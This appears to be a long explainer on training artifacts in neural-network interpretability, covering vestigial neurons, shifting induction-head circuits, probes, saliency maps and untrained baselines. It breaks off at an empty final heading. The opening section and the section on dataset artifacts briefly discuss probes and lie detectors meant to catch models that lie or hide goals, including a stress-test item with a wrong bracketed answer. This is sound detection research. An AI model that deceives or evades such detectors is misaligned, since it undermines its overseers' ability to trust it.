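# When apparent features in neural networks are artifacts of training

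## What a training artifact is

A training artifact is structure inside a neural network, or inside a tool for studying one, that exists or is as strong as it is because of how training went, not because it plays a role in the network's final computation. The term is used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks have learned by examining the numbers inside them as well as their outputs. Researchers usually find patterns in those numbers, such as a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and almost nothing else. Sometimes the network uses that neuron to recognise cats. In other cases the neuron is a product of the training procedure, the order of the data or the random values the network started with, and the network would do as well without it.

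Training artifacts matter for AI safety because researchers now use findings about a model's internals as evidence of whether it is honest, what it knows and whether it has hidden goals. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, describes lie detectors that use a model's internal numbers and were trained on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a knowing falsehood. A detector that responds to a by-product of training may pass every check on the model being studied but fail on a model that was trained differently.

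### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them until the outputs are good. A loss function puts a figure on how bad the outputs are. For a network that predicts quantities, a common choice is the mean squared error:

L = (1/2P) · Σₙ ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖²

Here P is the number of examples, yₙ is the right answer to example n, and ŷₙ is the network's answer. A language model uses a different loss, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the actual next word, but the procedure is the same. The gradient gives, for each weight w, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. A training run repeats this step thousands or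 millions of times, each time on a small batch of examples.

The people running the training choose the rest of the recipe. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in proportion to the gradient, as in the formula, while Adam rescales the step separately for each weight. A learning-rate schedule changes the step size during the run. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. For example, Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained small image classifiers by SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 128 images, used 20 seeds, and compared checkpoints between step 0 and step 10,000 of the last phase of training. Such choices carry assumptions, and Biderman, Khan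 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the peculiarities of each seed as noise.

In its plain form, the loss depends only on a network's outputs. If two networks give exactly the right output for every training example, both have a loss of zero and training stops changing them, however different they are internally.

### What interpretability methods look for

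A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often study the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A feature is a property of the input that researchers interpret the network as representing, often as a direction in activation space. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

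Researchers use several tools to find such things. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it (switch it off or replace its activation) and see how behaviour changes.

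*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, arranges these methods on a scale from correlational to causal. In its example, a probe may detect deceptive reasoning, but researchers need a targeted intervention to find out whether the detection was a false alarm.

### Same behaviour, different history

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, not on how the network computes them. A working definition of a training artifact is therefore anything inside the network that changes with its training history when its input-output behaviour is held fixed.

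Take a task with two parts. Given two numbers x₁ and x₂, the network must copy x₁ to output 1 and x₂ to output 2. Network M learns the x₁ part before the x₂ part, and network N learns them the other way round. Each has two hidden units between input and output. Suppose they end up like this:

| | Network M (x₁ first) | Network N (x₂ first) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 4x₁ | x₁ |
| Hidden unit 2 | x₂ | 4x₂ |
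| Output 1 | unit 1 ÷ 4 = x₁ | unit 1 = x₁ |
| Output 2 | unit 2 = x₂ | unit 2 ÷ 4 = x₂ |

The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic short, but Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that networks do tend to more strongly represent what they learn earlier (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*).

No test of the outputs can distinguish M from N, but their hidden units differ. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, x₁ accounts for 16/17 (94%) of the variance in M's hidden units and only 6% in N's. A researcher who treated variance as a measure of importance would conclude that M is mostly about x₁ and N mostly about x₂. A probe would recover both inputs perfectly from either network, and ablating hidden unit 1 would eliminate output 1 in both. Yet adding 1 to that hidden unit changes output 1 by 0.25 in M and by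 1 in N. Whether the two networks look alike therefore depends on which method the researcher uses.

More generally, if W₁ is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ is the matrix of weights out of it, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. A Q with ¼ and 4 on its diagonal turns M into N. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer. To show how much the hidden activations can vary, they chose a solution to a task about a hierarchy of items whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

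However, among the solutions with the smallest weights, the data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. In the copying task, the only such solution, up to a rotation, is the network whose hidden units are x₁ and x₂, where neither part dominates. Robustness to noise in the weights also ties the hidden representation to the task. The mathematics of Braun and colleagues describes which hidden representations are possible, regardless of how a network reached them, so experiments are needed to show that training history selects among them.

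Mutlu trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned to classify the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same batches. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared their activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The matched pairs' CKA was 0.139 below 1 on average, whereas that of M and N would be 0.88 below 1. In a separate test with five pairs, CKA was still 0.190 below 1 after 50,000 steps of shared training.

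That is decent evidence, but only for small networks and one easy dataset. The matched networks also disagreed on about 3% of images, so some of the internal difference may correspond to a difference in function. And 0.139 is hard to judge without knowing how far apart two networks would end up if they had the same task order but differently shuffled data.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose behaviour is closer to identical. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves images step by step. Another was trained with SGD to draw the same skull. Their individual neurons behave quite differently, and in the SGD network the parts of what should be one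 concept are scattered and mixed with parts of other concepts. Although the outputs match, the networks' histories differ in nearly every way, so this comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

Which differences between networks count depends on the measure of similarity. CKA, for example, ignores rotations, so it would give a perfect score to a network and a rotated copy of it, even if the orientation resulted from the training history. Structure that stays the same across training histories may also come from the architecture or the input data rather than from learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) requires an interpretability method's metrics to separate learned features from artifacts of those two sources. The usual check is an untrained baseline, the same analysis run on a network with random weights.

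### Four things the word covers

"Artifact" gets used for four situations that call for different checks.

Some structure is useful early in training and remains after the network stops needing it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. In the early and middle layers, these neurons appeared within the first few passes through the data and mattered most then; suppressing them later reduced accuracy only slightly. Such leftover structure is called vestigial, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared it to the human tailbone in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. Ablation can show that a trained network doesn't need a structure, but showing that the structure was once useful requires studying earlier checkpoints.

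The network makes full use of other structure, and training history explains only its size or orientation. M and N are examples of size. The standard example of orientation is a few residual-stream coordinates with very large values. Mathematically, no single coordinate should be special in a transformer, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that they could rotate a whole model, including its weights, with almost no effect on its loss. They tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, which treats each weight separately and so favours the axes along which the weights happen to be stored. The follow-up *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the effect disappears when SGD replaces Adam. Ablation can't reveal this kind of artifact, because removing a component the network uses does damage whatever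 its orientation.

Activations can also carry information about the training history itself. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a language model on six sets of facts one after another, and a probe could then distinguish the earliest set from the latest with about 90% accuracy. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes twin networks that learn different tasks, then the same one, and finish with identical outputs. A classifier can still identify which task came first from aspects of the weights that have no effect on the output. These signals are real, but a researcher may mistake them for something else, such as familiarity or truth, that happened to correlate with the order of training.

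Structure can also come from the tool's own training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features in one large dictionary recurred. The model's own training cannot explain this difference, since the model never changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable features collectively fall within regions of activation space that do recur, so the other 70% are not necessarily noise. Each may be an arbitrary axis within real structure. The obvious check is to retrain the tool on the same model.

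### Artifacts of the dataset

A probe can also learn the wrong property from its training examples. If every true statement in its training set is also a compliant answer, the probe may learn to detect compliance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on examples that separate such properties. In one test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the correct answer is given in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. All eight existing probes examined in the paper failed at least one of three tests of this type.

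This is a dataset artifact, and choosing better examples for the probe will fix it. A training artifact is in the model itself, so no choice of probe examples will remove it. The distinction is less obvious when the shortcut is in the model's own training data. A model that uses surface syntax to judge whether one sentence follows from another has learned a bad rule, but that rule produces its answers, so it is part of the computation and removing it would change the model's behaviour. The order and frequency of training examples count as history, in the sense used here, only to the extent that networks trained with different orders or frequencies end up doing the same thing.

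### Real and an artifact at once

Calling something an artifact explains it, but the explanation may cover only one of its properties. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report an easy property of its input (the value of one bit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other bits is odd). It reported both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its activations. Pushing the activations along the easy property's direction could flip the network's answer on that property for every test item without changing its answers on the hard one. But the direction's share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance. A smaller push was enough to flip the answer on the hard property, just as output 2 of network M needs a smaller push than output 1.

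Whether an unused leftover of training counts as a feature depends on the definition. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to behaviour, which would exclude the leftover. Lampinen and colleagues count any part of the activations that the property's value predicts, whether or not the network uses it. Under either definition, the easy direction is a feature whose strength is an artifact, so it is unhelpful to ask which of the two it is.

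Causal tests can also mislead. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that any interference with it does harm, even if it has no particular connection to French. She suggests looking at when the structure and the ability appear. If the structure is responsible for the ability, the two should arise together during training, and earlier checkpoints can show whether they did.

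## Neurons and circuits left over from early training

In the 2010s, researchers who examined image classifiers often found class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of picture. These neurons are easy to interpret, so many people took them for the meaningful units from which a network builds its answer. DeepMind (2018) compared deep learning's cat neurons, sentiment neurons and parentheses neurons to the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" of neuroscience. Later experiments showed that trained networks mostly do not rely on class-selective neurons, which raised the question of why they are there.

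### Removing selective neurons

The usual measure of selectivity is an index between 0 and 1:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero if the neuron never activates. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

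In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from several image classifiers and found that removing the most selective ones did not do the most damage, which suggests that the networks' decisions did not depend mainly on those units. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

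Removing neurons one at a time can mislead, though, because several neurons may carry the same information, in which case removing any one of them does nothing. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons, but when they removed many at once, selectivity looked mildly beneficial. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also argue that removing a neuron shows what happens when a network that trained with it loses it, but not whether the network had to develop that neuron.

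In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), the same two researchers therefore trained networks with a loss that penalized selectivity. A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet gained over 2% in test accuracy, and a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity. Ordinary accuracy hardly depends on selectivity, but in their follow-up work, less selective networks did better on naturally degraded images and worse on images altered to fool them.

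### The first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues looked for the origin of these neurons early in training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. They computed every unit's selectivity after each epoch. ResNet-50 processes an image in four successive groups of layers, numbered modules 4 to 7. Skip connections carry each layer's input past it, so the results of early layers can reach late layers directly.

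Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, mostly within the first few thousand batches. It fell over the next few epochs in modules 4, 5 and 6, settling at 0.2–0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and about 0.4 in module 6. It stayed at about 0.7 in module 7, the last module.

At different points in training, the researchers removed units from one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the loss of accuracy. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later on, while random removal did about the same damage throughout. Module 5 showed the trend less clearly. In module 7, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training. This is expected because the last layers have to separate the classes, and it means the network still uses the selective neurons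 there, rather than just retaining them from early training.

To test whether the early spike was necessary, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in modules 4 to 6. When they applied the penalty from the start, the spike never appeared and accuracy stayed well below normal. The network did almost as well as one with no penalty when they started at epoch 5, and starting at epoch 1 did about as little harm, so the penalty was damaging only during the first epoch.

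Ranadive and colleagues' explanation, which they present as speculation, is that a new network is close to linear. In the first epochs, the activations of module 4 closely resemble those of the later modules (measured by CKA), and then the similarity drops. They suggest that if early layers pick out classes crudely, the skip connections can carry the result almost directly to the output, giving the network a shortcut until its deeper processing develops.

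There is strong evidence that networks can do without these neurons at the end of training, but the evidence that the neurons did important work at the beginning is weaker than it first appears. In modules 4 to 6, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, even when selectivity was at its peak. The selective units in these modules were more important earlier in training than later, but they were never more important than the other units.

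The suppression experiment also has problems. When the researchers lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the spike delayed learning without permanently damaging it. The penalty was also so large that it might impair learning in an untrained network whatever it targeted. At the strength they used, an average selectivity of 0.4 adds 8 to the loss, whereas guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, modules 4 and 5 showed no early rise in selectivity, yet the penalty still impaired learning when it applied from the start.

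These results also don't fully support the word "vestigial". The selectivity curves are averages over whole modules, so they don't show that the selective neurons in the finished network are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch.

### "Interpretability Creationism"

Saphra's essay in The Gradient argues for studying how a model developed during training, rather than examining only the finished model. It opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a generous host, until an account of how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved made it clear that the bird was being tricked. Similarly, an observer who finds a selective neuron in a finished network will readily think of a purpose it could serve.

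Other possible explanations for the neuron have analogies in evolution. It may have lost its function, like the tailbone, or it may have been a precondition for something that developed later, as light sensitivity was for the eye. It may have competed with another structure, as a keen sense of smell can mean weaker sight, or it may be a side effect that never had a function, like junk DNA. Saphra thinks leftovers are plausible in language models because early and late training differ so much. Early on, these models behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and only later pick up more linguistic patterns.

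She proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. This is easy for models such as Pythia, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. In an example from her own work, she and her coauthors had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently, and they suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions. But one cluster might have contained the slower runs, which would eventually have moved to the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some models farther from the centre crossed over to the better cluster.

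Saphra concedes that gradient descent isn't literally evolution and that she has published analyses of finished models herself. Some claims, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, can be established without studying the model's training history. More importantly, causal claims require interventions, which watching a model train does not provide. Checkpoints can show that a structure peaked early and faded, but not whether anything depended on it at the time.

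### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann, Saphra and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case in which a leftover does nothing on inputs like the training data but determines the model's answers on other inputs.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nested rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal counts but bad nesting, where the two rules disagree. The table also includes a third, much cruder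 rule that looks only at the first symbol.

| String | Equal count | Nested | First symbol | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | familiar |
| `()))` | false | false | true | familiar |
| `))()` | false | false | false | familiar |
| `())(` | true | false | true | unfamiliar |
| `)()(` | true | false | false | unfamiliar |

The 270 models had one, two or three layers and differed in random seed, number of attention heads and weight decay. At each position in the input, an attention head assigns weights to the positions up to that point and copies in information from those with high weights. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. All the models got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

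On unfamiliar strings, some models followed the equal-count rule and some came close to the nested rule, but 18 answered according to the first symbol. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. None of the 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay behaved this way.

The first-symbol rule labels every true training string correctly but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The 18 models did far better than that on familiar strings, so they can't have relied on the rule alone there. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the rule comes from a vestigial circuit, which helped early in training and which the model later learned to suppress. The suppression would work on strings like those in training but fail on others. A test on familiar strings would then show nothing wrong, even though the circuit would still decide the answer to every unfamiliar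 one.

The role of weight decay fits this account. With weight decay, a gradient step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

where λ is the strength of the decay and η, as before, is the learning rate. The gradient keeps restoring weights that reduce the loss, while weights that make no difference fade. Weight decay should therefore prune leftovers, as earlier work cited by Li and colleagues had suggested.

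Li and colleagues, however, used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.001 or 0.01, and trained each model on a million strings. Even with a separate step for every string, the formula would leave an unused weight at 90% of its original size with the weaker decay and 37% with the stronger. Adam can shrink unused weights much faster if it also rescales the decay term. Otherwise, weight decay must have worked in some other way, perhaps by favouring one of two solutions that fit the training data equally well.

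Other evidence is suggestive. One-layer models that ended up with the equal-count rule often went through a phase when their accuracy on unfamiliar strings was about 55%, the same as the first-symbol rule's. But the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints. They also looked for this phase only in models that had already mastered the familiar strings, so the evidence doesn't show that the first-symbol rule helped the models before then.

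Nobody has located the circuit, and the models' answers can also be explained without suppression. A model that answers "true" only if the counts match and the first symbol is an opening bracket would be right on every training string. On the unfamiliar strings, where the counts always match, it would answer exactly as the 18 models did. The check on the first symbol would then be a redundant part of a rule that fits the data, and it might never have served as a rule by itself. "Vestigial" is a reasonable guess, but finding the circuit and following it through training would be a much better test.

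### Attention patterns that predict a rule they work against

The same experiment produced a structure that probably isn't vestigial, although it looks it. In many of the models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues found heads whose attention separated violations, positions where more brackets had closed than opened, from all other positions. The nested rule requires this information. Having such a head on familiar strings predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones well. Of the models that had one, 96% leaned towards the nested rule, and 68% of the models that leaned towards the nested rule had one.

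The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that always attended more to violations followed the nested rule less often after the change. Models with "sign-matching" heads, which attend more to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation, followed it more often. So the sign-matching pattern predicts that a model will follow the nested rule, even though the pattern makes models follow the rule less often.

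Li and colleagues reject the idea that sign-matching heads are left over from early training, because weight decay should make leftovers rarer but made these heads more common. They suggest instead that the heads are side effects of learning the nested rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Neither suggestion has much evidence yet.

Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so none of these heads would have seemed to matter in an ablation test on ordinary data. In a second experiment, 79 larger models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, but this time removing the pattern changed almost nothing.

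### Induction heads that stop doing induction

A language model can keep an ability while the components behind it change. The best-known case involves induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to the word that followed the first one and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie". Olsson and colleagues, who identified these heads in 2022, reported that they form suddenly during training.

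Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined whether the heads that form at that point are the same ones that perform induction at the end of training. Xu studied three models with roughly a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which routes each token (a word or part of a word) through only some of its components. At up to ten checkpoints per model, Xu fed in random tokens containing a repeated pair and measured each head's induction selectivity, which is its attention to the correct position divided by a baseline for other positions. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if this ratio was at least 50.

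The ability appeared early in all three models, but the set of heads kept changing. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. In OLMoE, L7H15 (head 15 in layer 7) was the most selective head at the first checkpoint, but its ratio fell from 165 to 3 by the end of training. The ratio for L6H1 fell from 156 to 1.

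L6H1 is not a leftover, and L7H15 probably isn't one either, although both look vestigial on these numbers alone. Each had turned into a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its previous occurrence, and Xu argues that finding the previous occurrence is itself a step in induction. Removing L6H1 from the finished model lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. Removing a group of faded heads that included L7H15 lowered it by 4.0 points. Both heads dropped out of the circuit only because the selectivity measure detects a single attention pattern.

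Pythia's three faded heads are better candidates. They became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. Removing all three lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit had just formed. In the finished model, removing them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, a change no larger than that from removing random heads. The heads helped with this task early in training and no longer do, which is close to the definition of vestigial.

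This is the most direct evidence for a leftover in a language model, because Xu removed the same heads early and late in training. However, it comes from a single training run. The finished models also got only 4–5% of the test right, so accuracy had little room to fall, although removing Pythia's final induction circuit did lower it by 3.8 points. The test covered only induction, so the heads may have taken on some other function.

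Similar changes occur in circuits for tasks other than induction, and across multiple training runs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examined how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", using Pythia-1B and ten differently seeded runs of Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B was 99% accurate by step 2,000 of 143,000. Two attention heads controlled the choice at first, and a different head took over later. Many of the neurons stayed the same but passed their information to a different head. All 21 neurons identified at step 18,000 had been in the circuit at step 8,000, and 18 were still in it at the end of training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that heads join and leave a circuit while its algorithm remains stable.

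### When removing a component helps, or does nothing

Some components help early in training and hurt performance later. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, followed three attention heads in Pythia-1B on a task that requires the right kind of closing bracket. They recorded how much removing a head reduced the model's score for the correct bracket relative to its score for a wrong one. Negative numbers mean the model did better without the head.

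| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| L7H5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| L7H2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

L7H4 was the most useful of the three heads at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 the model did better without it. This is weak evidence that L7H4 is a leftover from early training that became harmful, because its effect changed sign three times over five checkpoints. The effects are also small compared with the intact model's margin, which was about 3.5 on a harder version of the task.

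A negative effect doesn't show that a component is unused. Ji and colleagues found that parts of the last three layers consistently push the model away from the correct bracket, and they count those parts as members of the circuit. Removing a vestigial head should have almost no effect, and by that standard L7H4 and L7H5 look more vestigial at the end of training than at step 32,000.

A behavior that is harmful early in training can also stop being harmful later. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period of training in which a model does worse than chance because it already copies repeated names, but the components that later suppress the copying are still weak. Those components are important in the finished model, where there is little sign that the copying was once harmful.

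Finding that a head's removal has no effect is also ambiguous, because other heads may be able to do the same work. At step 32,000, Ji and colleagues removed the eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer one at a time, and the effects on the margin added up to 0.078. Removing all eight together reduced the margin by 2.80. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that such redundancy grows with training and scale. In one case, a model's accuracy at copying stayed at 95% whichever single head was removed. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed the ability grew from one or two in small models or early checkpoints to three in large models or late ones. Xu removed Pythia's faded heads together, so redundancy within the group can't have hidden their effect, though redundancy with heads outside it might have.

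## What interpretability methods find in untrained networks

An untrained network serves as a baseline for interpretability methods because it has learned nothing. If a method finds the same thing in a network before the first training step as in the finished model, the finding is not evidence of learning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many statistical tests at once. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. A probe may therefore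 beat chance on a trained model for reasons unrelated to training, so to show an effect of training it has to score higher on the trained model than on the random one.

If a method fails this test, its output can't show that the trained model has learned anything, though the model may still have done so.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S is the network's score for a class. A pixel gets a large value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

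*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) randomised the weights of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, layer by layer from the output, and compared the saliency maps after each step with the originals. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

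Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained small networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had not learned what a handwritten 0 looks like, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

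This happens because some of these methods behave like edge detectors. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the edges show up whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

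Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and treats the change in the maps as a sign that they reflect what the model responds to. The change may be weaker evidence than that. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for that reason alone.

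### Probes and control tasks

Probes on untrained language networks can be almost as accurate as probes on trained ones. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to label each word's grammatical role from the activations of LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. On part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, the probe on an untrained LSTM was 3 percentage points less accurate than the probe on the best trained model. On a harder task with 1,327 tags, the gap was 8 points.

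When the researchers gave the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than all the trained ones, and even worse than guessing each word's most common tag. They suspected that with plenty of data, a probe could recognise the words around a position and memorise which tags went with them. In support of this, they found that probes could identify neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one.

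Random networks also do well on whole sentences. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, fed trained word vectors into random networks and fitted a simple classifier to the outputs. The best random network for each of ten tasks scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, a trained sentence encoder, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. SkipThought used older word vectors, so that comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, most of the useful information was evidently in the word vectors, and the random networks preserved it.

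Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Run" might always be an adjective and "the" always a verb. A probe can learn this only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of neurons, is

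selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, whose hidden layer lets it memorise more. The table gives percentage accuracies on part-of-speech tagging. The untrained LSTM reads ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Network and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
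|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM, linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it learns the control task's meaningless tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control task also distinguishes ELMo's second layer from the untrained LSTM, although their real-task accuracies are almost equal. A probe on the second layer is worse at identifying individual words than a probe on the untrained LSTM, so more of its real-task accuracy must come from something else.

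*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74% on a control task. This made it the least selective probe tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels instead, and reports that this doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

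Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard check, and treat high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property. But high selectivity doesn't show that training put the property there, because untrained networks can have it too. The untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, far above the 4.5 of an MLP probe on a trained layer. A control task tests the probe, so researchers also need an untrained baseline to test the effect of training.

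### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

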